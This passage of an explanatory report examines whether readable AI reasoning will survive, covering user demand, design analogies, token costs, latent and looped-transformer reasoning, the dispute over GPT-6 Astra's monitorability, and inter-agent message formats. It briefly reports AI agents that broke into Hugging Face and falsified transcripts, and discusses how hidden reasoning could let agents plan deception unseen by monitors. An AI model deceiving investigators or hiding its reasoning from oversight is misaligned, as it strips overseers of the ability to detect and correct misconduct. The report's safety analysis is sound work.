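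A mixed result is quite possible. Users might still open the reasoning often after they see an error, but the rate might drop to 10% in high-stakes sessions where they see none. They would then be waiting for a visible failure before they read it, as many participants in *Looks Fine to Me* did. To find out what they miss, the team could go back to sessions whose errors came to light only weeks later and check whether anyone had opened the reasoning at the time.

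High-stakes sessions with an error are the most informative but also the rarest, and the team in this example would need 10,000 sessions to collect 100 of them. With those 100, the team could easily tell a rate of 10% from one of 80%, but not 60% from 70%. Following the same users matters because the average would also fall if keen readers left the product and less curious people replaced them. The button that opens the reasoning should stay in the same place all year, because moving it may change how often users click it.

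Users can open an AI's reasoning without reading it. Qiao, Haque and Hundhausen (2026), in *Beyond the Prompt*, observed ten experienced developers working with a coding agent. They warn that time spent viewing code does not show whether someone understood it. One developer's solution passed most of the tests, but the developer could not explain it. The developers who most often asked the agent to check its work also tended to spend the least time testing that work themselves. A product team could therefore record whether users correct or stop the agent after opening its reasoning, and occasionally ask them why the agent took a particular step.

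The team could measure demand more directly by switching the display off for a random group of users and counting how many switch it back on. Users who do so want the display, especially if they keep it on for months. But if a product shows only a summary of the reasoning, this test measures demand for the summary, not for readable raw reasoning.

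## Test the comparison with skeuomorphic design

In 2013 Apple removed most of the imitation leather, paper and raised buttons from its iPhone and iPad software because it judged that people no longer needed them. A company that removes its reasoning display because users have stopped opening it can cite this as a precedent. Whether readable reasoning is the same kind of feature depends on what those older features did and what happened after Apple removed them.

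### What Apple removed and why

A skeuomorph is a feature that designers keep from an older object for its familiar look after it has lost its original function. Some potters, for example, decorated clay pots with imitations of the rivets that hold metal pots together. Apple's iBooks app displayed digital books on a bookshelf for much the same reason.

The shaded buttons in early iPhone software are a less clear case. A physical button sticks out so that a finger can press it. A button on a touchscreen doesn't need a raised edge for that, but the shading still shows people where to tap, which the leather on a calendar app does not.

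Apple's design chief, Jony Ive, explained the change in an interview covered in TechRadar's *Jony Ive reveals work only began on iOS 7 back in November*. He said that when his team began work on iOS 7, "people had already become comfortable with touching glass". MacStories' *USA Today Interviews Jony Ive and Craig Federighi* reports a technical reason from Apple's software chief, Craig Federighi. He said the old shadow effects had distracted from the limitations of earlier screens, which the newest ones no longer had. MacStories points out that iOS 7 also ran on two iPads without the new screens.

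Apple also had commercial reasons for the change. Microsoft had introduced "flat" design, which avoids imitation depth and texture, on its phones in 2010. Liedtke (2013), in *iOS 7*, reported that competition had slowed Apple's growth and that its shares had fallen 38% from their peak. A usability researcher told him that iPhone and iPad users seemed quite happy with the existing design. So users' experience made the change possible, but there is little sign that they had asked for it.

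### What the change cost

*From skeuomorphism to flat design* (Urbano, Guerreiro and Nicolau, 2020) tested the two styles on 20 people aged 20 to 40 and 20 aged about 65 to 77. The older group took an average of 22.3 seconds to find a flat icon and 11.3 seconds to find a skeuomorphic one. The table gives the error rates for two other tasks.

| Task | Younger, skeuomorphic | Younger, flat | Older, skeuomorphic | Older, flat |
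|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picking out everything clickable on a page | 6% | 11% | 10% | 25% |
| Completing an errand across several pages | 9% | 6% | 13% | 35% |

The younger group's small improvement on the second task may be due to chance. When the younger participants had a goal to work towards, they apparently coped well with flat design, whereas the older group made far more mistakes. Fifteen of the 20 older participants preferred the skeuomorphic style. None of the younger ones did, but 13 of them chose a compromise that keeps some shadow and depth, rather than the fully flat version.

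This was a small study on a laptop with a mouse, and the earlier research that Urbano and colleagues review is contradictory. In one experiment, people were quickest to find abstract icons and slowest to find skeuomorphic ones. In another, flat design helped expert users work faster, as one would expect if skeuomorphic design were mainly a learning aid.

A larger experiment by the consultancy Nielsen Norman Group, reposted by BINUS International, helps explain what people miss. The consultancy made two versions of each of nine web pages, one with strong cues to what was clickable and one with weak cues, and tracked the eye movements of 71 people as they looked for a particular link or button. With weak cues, people took 22% longer and their gaze stopped at 25% more points. The delay would usually be smaller over a whole task, because people spend much of their time reading. Gaze patterns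 hardly differed on three of the nine pages, including two with little content, a conventional layout and targets that stood out.

Some of the strong cues in this experiment were blue underlined links, which don't imitate any physical object. The problem therefore came from losing information about what was clickable, rather than a familiar look. A designer could remove the leather texture from a calendar app without causing this problem, as long as the buttons still looked like buttons.

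Experience did not make up for the lost information either. In *Long-Term Exposure to Flat Design*, Meyer (2015) argued that weak cues teach people over time to click and hover uncertainly. She wrote that younger adults might be better at spotting subtle cues, but they enjoyed the uncertainty no more than anyone else.

Apple could at least change course easily. In September 2025 it released Liquid Glass, a translucent design that many people found hard to read. RTÉ reports that the first update, two months later, let users reduce the transparency. According to an opinion piece in TapSmart, buttons stopped looking like buttons after iOS 7, and Liquid Glass made some controls feel tactile again.

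### The case that AI is in the same phase

Several designers and writers think that today's AI products are at the stage touchscreens had reached before 2013. Christmann makes this comparison explicitly in *A New Twist on Two Old Morphisms*, using the example of an automated bank line that lists what callers can say, then repeats a caller's request and asks for confirmation. Newcomers need this, but he expects designers to remove such aids as people get used to talking to machines, as Apple removed the shading from its calculator buttons.

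Chat windows borrow heavily from conversations between people. *Beyond Anthropomorphism* (Cheng and Murthy, 2026) gives the examples of turn-taking, text that appears as if someone were speaking, blinking dots and artificial "thinking" delays, all of which resemble features of messaging apps. Cheng and Murthy want interfaces that make the differences between AI and people more visible. *The Death of the Chatbot* (Marusic, 2026) predicts that people will remember the chat box as a primitive interface, like punch cards.

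Some evidence suggests that chat suits certain work badly. One Useful Thing's *Claude Dispatch and the Power of Interfaces* describes a small study in which financial professionals used GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to value a company. The AI made them more productive, but long answers and unrequested suggestions overwhelmed them and appeared to cancel some of the gain. Less experienced workers suffered most, which counts against the idea that chat eases beginners into using AI.

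The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman has long objected to human-like machines. FlowingData quotes his suggestion that a chatbot refusing a request state plainly that OpenAI designed the model not to respond to requests of that kind, instead of apologizing. In a book excerpt in *Hitting the Books*, he draws on the historian Lewis Mumford's view that successful technologies move away from human forms. He describes a team that planned to have a rescue robot text its operators about what it was "seeing", when a photo or video would have given them more detail, faster. *On AI Anthropomorphism* similarly argues that human-like phrasing is an understandable initial design that developers should move beyond.

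The robot's messages are the best analogy for the view that written reasoning is a passing phase. People explain their thinking step by step because others can't see it. A machine that writes out its reasoning may be copying a human limitation, and if experienced users judge the machine by its results, they have little reason to read that reasoning. The experiments and usage data on reassurance and supervision fit this account fairly well.

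Cash machines may have gone through such a phase. According to TechRaisal, early ones showed smiling human faces, which disappeared as people grew comfortable with the technology. But human-like designs can also fail because people expect too much of them. ATM Marketplace describes a prototype cash machine at two Australian banks with a cartoon grandmother called "Granny", and an experiment in which a computer commented on people's methods. Participants in the experiment began to assume the computer was cleverer than it was, then became angry when it fell short. More capable AI will disappoint people less often, so this reason for dropping human-like design is getting weaker.

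### The case for keeping chat and personas

Xiao, Ng and colleagues (2025), in *Humanizing Machines*, defend human-like design as something developers can adjust to suit the user's purpose. They argue that familiar language makes a system easier to use, and that a companion app needs more of it than a code-completion tool. They also want the human-like signals to match what the system can do.

Chat also has a practical advantage. A calculator has few functions and can give each one a button, but no designer can make a button for every request people might make of a general AI model. *The Bitter Layout* (Piras, 2025) argues that AI products keep converging on chat because a prompt box can accommodate new capabilities. *AI Is Changing How We Think About the Digital World* (Erler, 2025) treats conversation as the successor to skeuomorphic design, since people who can ask for information no longer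 need pictures of folders and desktops.

Critics of the chat window often still favor conversation with AI. One Useful Thing attributes the success of the AI agent OpenClaw to people being able to message it through apps such as WhatsApp, and concludes that they want agents they can reach in the way they talk to people. People will probably keep asking for things in ordinary language even if the scrolling window full of long answers disappears, as it may well do.

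Personas may last for reasons that have little to do with users' needs. Apple's designers had to draw the stitched leather, but a language model picks up much of its human manner from its training text. Amanda Askell, who works on Claude's character at Anthropic, makes this point in *Why Do A.I. Chatbots Use 'I'?* (2025), a New York Times article. Companies would have to do extra work to remove that manner, and they may not want to. *Robert* (Hindi, 2025) quotes the information scientist Lionel Robert, who calls users' dependence on human-like chatbots problematic but "good for business".

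### Four questions for each feature

A feature's borrowed appearance is not enough to show whether it will disappear or whether anyone would miss it. It is more useful to ask whether the feature has a practical function or only reassures users, who benefits from it, who bears the burden of providing it, and whether a company could restore it after removing it. The shading on Apple's buttons had some practical function and helped older users most. It took effort from Apple's designers, and a software update could bring it back.

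The table applies the questions to four features of AI products. The answers are judgements, and those about chat and personas rest more on argument than measurement.

| Feature | Work or reassurance? | Who benefits? | Who pays? | Can a company restore it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat format | Mostly work, because it accepts any request | Users with varied requests, and companies adding new functions | Users who have to search long answers for what they need | Yes, by changing the interface |
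| Persona | Both | Users who find it easier or more pleasant, and companies that gain loyal customers | Users who come to trust or depend on it too much | Largely, through instructions or further training |
| Reasoning summary | Mostly reassurance, with some use in finding faults | Users and outside developers | The company that produces it, and users who wait for it | Yes, while the raw reasoning remains readable |
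| Raw reasoning | Work, at least on hard tasks | Users, through better answers, and anyone who has to check the model | Customers, who pay for every token | Only with new training or a new design, and never for past events |

Raw reasoning differs from the other three features because the model uses it to compute answers on hard tasks. Without it, the model would lose some of its ability, whereas a clay pot works just as well without its rivets. On easy tasks, where the text may not affect the answer, raw reasoning is much more like a skeuomorph.

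But the model does not need the text to be *readable*, as the shorthand in the school notebooks example shows. Plain English could become a skeuomorph in the strict sense, a form inherited from human writing that the computation no longer needs. A safety team would still need it, because the team cannot detect misconduct in text it cannot follow, so readable language is more like the functional shading on a button than the decorative leather on a calendar.

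The comparison also fails because experience can replace visual cues but not explanations of an AI agent's particular actions. After a year, phone users can manage with fainter cues because they know where the buttons are. Someone who has used an AI agent for that long knows roughly how reliable it is, but can't tell from experience why it deleted a particular file this afternoon, because that information is new each time.

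The people who would lose most also have little influence over what users prefer. In the study by Urbano and colleagues, a company that asked only the younger participants would have dropped the skeuomorphic style without objection, and the older ones would then have made more mistakes. If readable reasoning disappeared, the loss would first affect monitors and investigators, and many users would not notice.

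Restoring readable reasoning would also be harder than turning down the transparency of Liquid Glass. A developer whose models reasoned in a private shorthand would have to train them differently and might lose performance, and the old transcripts would still be unreadable. If the agents that broke into Hugging Face had reasoned in such a shorthand, investigators could not have learned what those agents had been planning from a later model with clear reasoning.

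### Records that survived without users asking

Flight recorders show that a form of record-keeping can last for decades with almost no demand from ordinary users. They store flight data and the sound in an airliner's cockpit. Passengers don't choose an airline for its recorders, and some pilots objected strongly to having their conversations recorded, but governments made the recorders compulsory. Australia was the first country to require cockpit voice recorders, after a crash in Queensland in 1960.

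Flight recorders are rarely needed, but it would be a mistake to remove them for that reason. They are valuable when a flight goes wrong, and most of the benefit goes to people who fly later. Similarly, if users rarely open an AI's reasoning, that is poor evidence that the record is worthless.

The law has to specify what the record must contain and how long it must be kept. When a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines plane in January 2024, the cockpit recorder kept only two hours of sound, and the relevant part was overwritten before anyone secured the recorder. Congress passed a law that year requiring 25 hours.

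The comparison with flight recorders has two weaknesses. First, a recorder is a separate device, and the plane flies just as well without it. Requiring one adds some cost and weight, while requiring readable reasoning would restrict how the AI itself works and could make it less capable. Second, a recorder's sensors measure altitude and speed independently of the pilots, whereas a model writes its own reasoning and can leave things out. The cockpit voice recording is a closer match, because pilots know about it and could be careful what they say. Many countries restrict the use of these recordings for punishment, partly to keep pilots candid. Developers have a similar reason not to penalise a model for what it writes in its chain of thought.

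Source code has survived without any such law. Programmers write software in languages people can read, and a program called a compiler usually translates it into machine instructions. Users never ask to see the source code of their banking app, and most programmers never read the compiled instructions. But programmers keep the source code because they need it to fix and extend the software. A company that loses it can keep running the software but will struggle to change it. Tools can partly reconstruct source code from the compiled program, but usually without the original names and comments that explained it.

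Programmers write readable source code first, and the compiler derives the program from it by fixed rules. A model produces its chain of thought, so correcting a sentence in it may change one answer but doesn't change the model. A chain of thought is also a less dependable account of what the machine does than source code is. In this respect, reasoning on easy tasks resembles code comments. The compiler ignores comments, so a comment can be clear and still describe something the program no longer does.

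AI developers share some of the programmers' motive. They read raw reasoning to find out why a model fails or how it has exploited a flaw in its training, which would be harder if the text became illegible. But they depend on readable reasoning less than programmers depend on source code, because they can still improve a model by scoring its answers. And if automated tools could interpret a model's shorthand, developers could keep their monitors running and would lose much of their own need for plain language, while outside investigators would have to trust the translation.

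## Work out what readable reasoning costs and what hidden reasoning saves

Readable reasoning is expensive compared with keeping source code, which costs a software company almost nothing. A model has to produce its reasoning one token at a time, and somebody pays for every token. A developer could save some of that money by training its models to write less, to write in shorthand, or to do more of their reasoning in internal numbers instead of text. The incentive to do any of these depends on how much it would save.

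### How much a token can carry

If a model chooses each token from a vocabulary of 200,000, a token carries at most log₂(200,000), or about 17.6, bits of information. Just before each choice, the model's last layer holds a vector, or list of numbers. A vector of 8,192 numbers with 16 bits each can hold 131,072 bits, more than 7,000 times as much as the token. *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs*, a 2025 overview of the debate, quotes a similar comparison from the forecasting scenario AI 2027, in which a token carries about as much information as one of the thousands of numbers in the vector.

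The factor of 7,000 greatly overstates what hidden reasoning could gain. Many numbers in a vector rise and fall together, their last digits are mostly noise, and the remaining information is useful only if later layers have been trained to use it. *What Makes Effective Supervision in Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) therefore counts the effective bits per number and argues that the total can still be well above a token's. As a made-up example, if each of the 8,192 numbers contributed 0.01 bits, the vector would carry 82 bits, about as much as five tokens.

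The vector's contents also aren't lost when the model picks a token. A transformer stores numbers from every layer in its key-value cache and can use them when it processes later tokens. But this information only moves up through the layers. The tenth layer can use what the ninth computed for earlier words, while the bottom layer can use nothing from the top except the chosen token. Hidden reasoning would let more information pass from the top layer to the bottom, in a model that already carries a lot of information forward by other routes.

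Many calculations need to pass only a few bits that way. In the school notebooks example, the subtotal of 72 euros fits into seven bits. A vector's extra capacity should help more when the next step depends on a lot of information at once, such as several half-explored routes through a maze.

But ordinary prose carries far less than 17.6 bits per token, because most words are predictable. A token the model had a 90% chance of choosing carries only 0.15 bits. This redundancy helps people follow the text, but the model runs a full forward pass for every predictable word.

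### What a long chain of thought costs

Prices and speeds vary, so this example uses round numbers. A company charges 10 dollars per million tokens, and its model writes 100 tokens per second. A hard question takes 20,000 tokens of reasoning, or 5,000 if the model uses shorthand.

| Text | Tokens | Cost | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning in full sentences | 20,000 | 20 cents | 3 min 20 s |
| The same reasoning in shorthand | 5,000 | 5 cents | 50 s |
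| The answer | 300 | 0.3 cents | 3 s |

When a model reasons in full sentences, the reasoning makes up more than 98% of both the bill and the wait. A single user may not mind paying 20 cents for a hard question. Latent.Space's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) puts the cost of using Astra as an AI engineer at under 6 dollars an hour, far below an engineer's wage. But a business that sends 100,000 such questions a month would pay 20,000 dollars for full sentences and 5,000 for shorthand.

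Developers also pay for the reasoning a model writes during training. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts each problem many times. With 10,000 problems, 16 attempts at each and 20,000 tokens per attempt, it writes 3.2 billion tokens, which would cost 32,000 dollars at the price above. A developer pays its own costs rather than the retail price, and real training runs can be much larger, but shorthand would still cut the number of tokens by three quarters.

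A developer can shorten the reasoning by subtracting a penalty for length from the training score. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, the penalty is 0.01 for every 1,000 tokens of reasoning, and readability doesn't affect the score. A correct answer then scores 0.80 if the model reasons for 20,000 tokens in full sentences, and 0.95 if it reasons for 5,000 tokens in shorthand. Even if the model were always right in full sentences and wrong one time in ten in shorthand, shorthand would average 0.85, so training would still favour it.

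Such a penalty rewards every saved token equally, however the saving affects readers. A model can stop checking the same step four times, which makes the text easier to read. It can also leave out steps that it can manage within a forward pass, which makes the text less complete. Or it can drop small words or give short words private meanings.

Invented abbreviations like "vb72" save fewer tokens than their short length suggests, because vocabularies usually have a single token for a common English word but split an unfamiliar string into several. This makes a model somewhat more likely to keep using plain words, but not to keep their usual meanings, since "table" takes one token whether it means a piece of furniture or "carry the seven".

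### Feeding the last vector back

Latent reasoning avoids the cost of writing by leaving the steps in internal numbers. Coconut, a method that Hao and colleagues introduced in 2024, was an influential early version. It works as follows:

1. The model reads the question and computes its last vector as usual.
2. Instead of choosing a token, it feeds this vector into the bottom layer as if it were the next word.
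3. It repeats this for a set number of steps.
4. It then goes back to choosing tokens and writes the answer.

*Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) gives the rule for methods of this kind, here slightly simplified:

hₜ = F(x, e₁, …, eₜ), eₜ₊₁ = g(hₜ)

Here x is the question, F is the transformer and hₜ is the last vector at step t. The function g either leaves that vector unchanged or applies a learned adjustment, and the result is the next input, eₜ₊₁. Coconut's training started with written steps and gradually replaced them with vectors.

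*Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) discusses results in which written reasoning did better on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, with 42.9% correct, while Coconut did better on ProsQA, a test that requires searching through many possible connections, with 97.0%. According to the paper, written reasoning commits to one path at each step, which suits exact calculation, while a vector can keep several paths open.

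Coconut still needs one forward pass per vector, so it saves time only when it uses fewer vectors than written reasoning would use tokens.

### Running the same layers again

Recurrent depth adds computation without adding steps to the sequence. *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026) calls Coconut "horizontal", because every latent step makes the sequence longer, and recurrent depth "vertical", because the model stays where it is and runs some of its layers again. A typical looped transformer has entry layers that run once, a middle block that runs several times, and exit layers that choose the token. The update rule for the block is:

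sₜ = B(e, sₜ₋₁), for t = 1, …, r

The entry layers turn the text into e. In each round, the block B combines e with its previous result, sₜ₋₁. After r rounds, B passes sᵣ to the exit layers. B uses the same weights (the numbers a model learns in training) in every round. Simpler versions feed B only its previous result.

*SMELT* (2026), a paper from Tsinghua University, ByteDance and elsewhere, gives a formula for the resulting depth. A model with L layers that runs m of them r times has an effective depth of L + (r − 1)m. A 12-layer model that runs its middle six layers twice therefore has an effective depth of 18. Huginn, a research model from 2025, had eight layers but ran the middle four an average of 32 times during training, for an average effective depth of 132.

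Running a model's layers more times increases its depth and the computing per token without adding weights. The machine-learning author Sebastian Raschka gives the example of Nanbeige 4.2, an open-weight model that runs its 22 layers twice. Its weights take up no more memory than those of an ordinary 22-layer model, but it needs almost twice the computing. Its developers found that further passes brought hardly any gain and made training much slower.

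If the price and speed in the earlier example followed the amount of computing, running every layer twice would double the cost and the wait for each token. The model would then save money and time only if it wrote fewer than 10,000 tokens instead of 20,000. Kahn (2026), in *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step*, describes recurrent depth as a way to use less computing per prompt. It can do that if the model writes much less or if a small looped model replaces a large one, but looping alone increases the computing needed for each token.

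Looping also hides some steps from the reader. The construction in *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers* (2026) writes one token for every L consecutive steps and keeps the steps in between in its internal state. With L set to three, the model could multiply the number of notebooks by their price, subtract the discount and add the delivery charge, and a reader would see only "60". A large L makes the procedure harder to learn, because the written examples show only every L-th step.

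In the usual design, the loops start over for each token, so limiting the number of loops also limits how many successive steps the model can compute before it writes the next token. Some designs save memory by letting the first loop for a new token read what the last loop stored for earlier tokens. Hidden reasoning can then continue from one token to the next, regardless of what the model writes, so a low number of loops does much less to limit it.

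### What the experiments show

Looping was at first an inefficient choice for developers with a fixed computing budget. *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?* (2026) held computing per token almost constant and found that running one block r times helped a model about as much as r^0.46 separate blocks. Two rounds were equivalent to 1.4 blocks, and eight rounds to 2.6. Looping did save memory. At eight rounds, one model's weights shrank from 2.55 to 0.98 gigabytes.

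Looped models did better when they were built as mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many small sub-networks. A second pass can then use different sub-networks instead of repeating the same operations. In *Sparse Layers are Critical to Scaling Looped Language Models* (2026), these looped models slightly outperformed ordinary ones at equal training compute, but mixture-of-experts models without loops did better still. Gao, Chen and colleagues acknowledge in *Loop the Loopies!* (2026) that using extra compute for more parameters has usually worked better than using it for loops. But their own 20-billion-parameter model, which runs its layers twice, beat standard models trained with the same compute.

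*SMELT* has the most careful comparison, because its models were closely matched in compute per token, total size and cache memory. Models with up to 54 billion parameters needed 6.8% to 18.0% less training compute to reach the same prediction quality when they ran the middle half of their layers twice. The gains were largest on code. Running those layers twice worked better than running them three or four times.

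More loops can also make training unstable. In *Looping Beyond Twice* (2026), a small six-layer model predicted text slightly worse with three loops than with one. Training collapsed at six and nine loops unless measures were taken to stabilise it.

These studies mostly compare looped models with unlooped ones and leave open whether latent reasoning can replace written reasoning. Fan, Svete and Lee (2026) tested this more directly in *Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers*. Earlier latent methods had fallen behind written reasoning in mathematics on models above one billion parameters, and the gap grew with model size. Their method, LOTUS, places a fixed number of blank positions between the question and answer and refines them together over a few rounds. On a model with three billion parameters, it came within one point of written reasoning on GSM8K.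 Its thinking phase was 2.5 times faster than reasoning written in bare mathematical expressions and 6.9 times faster than reasoning written in sentences.

A 6.9-fold speed-up would cut the wait in the earlier example from 200 seconds to 29. But it was measured on school problems with a small model, and LOTUS was trained on written solutions, with each blank position pushed towards the matching token in a correct chain of thought. This training also let Fan and colleagues read most of the steps back out of the vectors. Training a model only on its final answers would do nothing to keep its vectors so close to words.

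Loops can also make written reasoning more useful. *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) reports that a coding model gained more from loops and written reasoning together than the sum of its gains from each alone. The suggested reason is that the text divides a problem into steps while the loops improve the work on each step. If this holds for larger models, developers that adopt loops will still want a chain of thought, though perhaps a shorter one.

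### Why developers still use text

Text makes training much faster. Pretraining documents already exist, so a transformer can be trained to predict the tenth word and the thousandth at the same time. A Coconut-style model has to finish one position before it can start the next, because the vector from one is the input to the next. Recurrent depth largely avoids this because its loops happen within each position, which may be why companies have adopted it first.

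Loops still slow training down. *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs* points out that a deeper model takes longer to process each batch of data and that training runs rarely last more than six months. The model therefore gets through fewer batches, and making them larger compensates only to a point. Models also have no collection of recorded thought vectors to learn from, whereas people have written down a great deal of step-by-step reasoning.

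Written steps are also easy to work with. A developer can sample fifty solutions to a problem, compare the results, find the line where one went wrong, correct it and let the model continue from there. A reader of *13 Arguments* suggested having a model add comments on its own mistakes to its reasoning, continue from the improved text, and train on whatever worked. Tokens may also stop small errors from accumulating. A slightly inaccurate vector still yields exactly the token "72", whereas in a chain of vectors the inaccuracy passes into the next step.

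Written reasoning helps with debugging and can also serve as training material. OpenAI has used it to train models on its safety rules. A model that reasoned only in vectors would still have to write emails and programs in languages people use, and translating its reasoning into them would offset some of its advantage.

None of this means text will always be better. The overview makes no confident prediction, but it says companies probably wouldn't keep visible reasoning for long if models without it proved much more capable.

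### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

On 1 September 2026, two days before OpenAI released Astra, The Information reported that the model used recurrent depth. It added that OpenAI had limited the technique to keep the reasoning readable.

Safety researchers were alarmed. Hashim quotes Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote that the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, thought OpenAI seemed to have crossed one of the industry's few red lines. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Kahn that the step was "potentially reckless" and pointed to the Hugging Face investigation. Others worried less about Astra than about competitors, who might copy the technique and take it further.

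A few hours after the report, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warned that confused reporting could set off "a race into unmonitorability" and said Astra's depth was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. He did not deny that Astra used recurrence. He also called chain-of-thought monitoring fragile and said it was getting harder for reasons unrelated to architecture.

*How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* takes the statement as reassuring and guesses that Astra runs its layers three or four times. It argues that 32 layers run twice are no harder to monitor than 64 layers run once, since the depth is equal. Raschka likewise called looping "just a tiny architectural tweak" and added that a larger ordinary model also wouldn't need to write as much.

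Greenblatt replied that Pachocki had described only the current setting, and that OpenAI might be able to run the same model with many more loops, perhaps after a little extra training. He said a later model might also make large increases natural. With extensive latent reasoning, he said, agents like those that falsified transcripts in the Hugging Face attack could prepare a much more elaborate deception without writing it down.

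The published experiments only partly support this worry. In *Scaling Laws for Looped Mixture of Experts* (2026), raising the number of loops from one to five while the model was in use lifted its overall score from 36.6 to 46.9, so some models do improve with more loops. But *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?* notes that running language models for more loops than they had in training has not worked reliably. The largest looped models with published designs also tend to use few loops. It is unknown whether these findings apply at Astra's scale, and OpenAI has a much larger budget than the academic groups for finding out.

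Doubling a model's depth may also matter more than it seems. Geoffrey Irving, another safety researcher, asked specialists in circuit complexity and concluded that a limit on depth is useful only if it is very low. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* cites an earlier estimate that 1.3 times as many layers double the length of the tasks a model can do without writing out its reasoning. On that estimate, twice the layers would allow tasks about six times as long. The estimate is uncertain, and loops probably add less than new layers do.

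Fears of imitation have some basis. According to a note from the brokerage Huatai Securities, covered in 第一财经's *华泰证券：GPT-6 Astra发布，Loop Transformer或打开新Scaling路径* (2026), the Chinese developer Zhipu has made effective depth one of its main scaling directions and has completed its first experiments.

### Astra's short, dense reasoning

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes Astra's chains of thought as shorter and less informative than those of GPT-5.6 Sol, and attributes this to the model having both less need and less inclination to write. The UK AI Security Institute found Astra's style more compressed than that of the two previous models. Its testers could generally understand the raw reasoning, but it contained more unclear phrases, some of which they expected to make sense in context. They also saw early signs that the text became harder to read in later turns of long tasks.

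Some compression came before Astra. In an excerpt in the system card, GPT-5.5 wrote "Need follow weird instruction", without a subject or an article. The phrase is still easy to understand, and it illustrates how a model can save tokens without making its reasoning much harder to read, at least at first.

The dispute over architecture is partly about why the reasoning is so short. Raschka (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, attributes it to ability, because a stronger model makes fewer mistakes and has less to go back over. He observes that OpenAI's smaller GPT-5.6 Luna used 80% more tokens than Sol to reach similar performance, and that nobody concluded Sol was harder to interpret. According to Gizmodo, Korbak, who works on alignment at OpenAI, also blamed the decline in monitorability on growing intelligence rather than changes in architecture.

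Raschka's explanation fits the shorter text well but does not explain the unclear phrases, since a model that makes fewer mistakes could write a short proof in clear English. Pressure to save tokens would explain both the short text and the unclear phrases, but OpenAI has not said that it penalised length in training Astra. To measure the effect of the loops, OpenAI would have to train two models that differ only in whether they have loops, and compare what they write. Outsiders can't do this, and they don't know how many loops Astra uses or how it would perform with more.

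If Raschka and Korbak are right, avoiding recurrent depth would do little to stop the decline in written reasoning, because ordinary models would also write less of it as they improved. To prevent this, a developer would have to give up some ability or deliberately train models to write fuller reasoning.

### Which pressures depend on users

Users influence some of these costs and benefits, while others would affect developers even if no user ever expressed a preference.

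| Pressure | Favours | Depends on users? |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting time | Short or latent reasoning | Yes, when someone is waiting |
| Cost per token | Short or latent reasoning | Partly, because developers also pay for training |
| Growing ability within one pass | Less text | No |
| Limited memory for weights | Looped layers | No |
| Training in parallel on human writing | Text | No |
| Sampling and correcting steps | Text | No |
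| Finding faults | Readable text | Partly, because developers also debug |

Some users want to read the reasoning, but nearly all want quick and cheap answers, and the demand for speed and low prices is likely to last longer. People who have stopped reading a chain of thought still notice when it takes three minutes. A product team that asks users only about speed and price will therefore hear many reasons to shorten the reasoning and few to keep it clear.

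Strong demand for readable reasoning would not remove the pressure to replace it with hidden reasoning, which would still save developers money on billions of training tokens that no customer sees. Each new model would probably still be able to solve more without writing out its steps.

The technical reasons for keeping reasoning in text are more dependable than user demand, at least for now, but most of them don't require plain English. A developer can sample and score shorthand as easily as full sentences. Of the pressures in the table, only the need to find faults gives a developer a direct reason to keep the text readable.

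## Choose the language in which AI agents talk to each other

When several AI agents share a task, they write mostly to each other. A planner might send its plan to a critic, which sends its objections to a third agent, and the user sees only the result. Users who no longer read a single agent's reasoning are unlikely to ask for these messages and may not know they exist.

The messages are also expensive. In many systems, each one joins a shared history that every agent rereads before its turn. If 20 more turns follow a 1,000-token message, agents write 1,000 tokens and read 20,000, although reading costs less per token. *What Should Agents Say?* (Huang, Wu and Zhang, 2026) points out that costs grow fastest when agents forward their full reasoning. Agents can also send a great many messages. *Neuralese in plain English* (Baronchelli, 2026) notes that the agents involved in the Hugging Face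 break-in exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Designers therefore have the strongest reason to shorten the messages between agents, which are also the text users are least likely to defend.

### Two experiments from 2017

Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017), in *Deal or No Deal?*, trained agents to divide books, hats and balls that were worth different numbers of points to each side. The agents first imitated 5,808 human negotiations, then practised against another agent to win more points. When both agents learned at the same time, their language drifted away from human language, since only the final deal earned points. The researchers therefore kept one agent fixed and had the other imitate people again after every four rounds of practice.

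*Translating Neuralese* (Andreas, Dragan and Klein, 2017) studied agents that had never used words. Each controlled a simulated car at a crossing, could not see the other car, and sent it lists of numbers, which the paper suggested calling "neuralese". The paper translated each message by looking for the human phrase that would give a listener the same belief about the sender's situation. A simulated human listener then chose which of two situations a translated message came from. It was right 57% of the time, compared with 77% for messages written by people and 50% for guessing.

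Andreas and colleagues also warn against judging a translation by whether it leads the listener to do the right thing. A false statement can lead to the right action, so a translation that keeps the agents working well together may still mislead an auditor.

### Plain language and structured formats

A reader of the log can recover everything in a plain-language message, but agents often send more than the recipient needs. Huang and colleagues compared five ways of passing work from one agent to the next. In a chain of four agents, forwarding the full text used the most tokens and scored well below the best alternatives. Short summaries were unreliable because they sometimes left out what the next agent needed.

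Their own format keeps only the action, the evidence behind it and the result. In one test, two agents each held half the evidence for a question. With the largest model, switching from free-form messages to the format cut tokens per problem from 8,857 to 4,821 and raised the score from 50.1 to 61.5 out of 100. Across all their comparisons, the format saved an average of 38.7% of tokens.

A structured format saves tokens and time when it leaves out words. *LDP* (2026) compared the same kind of message in plain text (1,215 tokens), in the common data format JSON (1,128) and in short labelled fields (765). The labelled fields cut the time from 24.1 to 14.0 seconds with no measurable loss of quality. JSON saved few tokens because it kept mostly the same prose and added punctuation.

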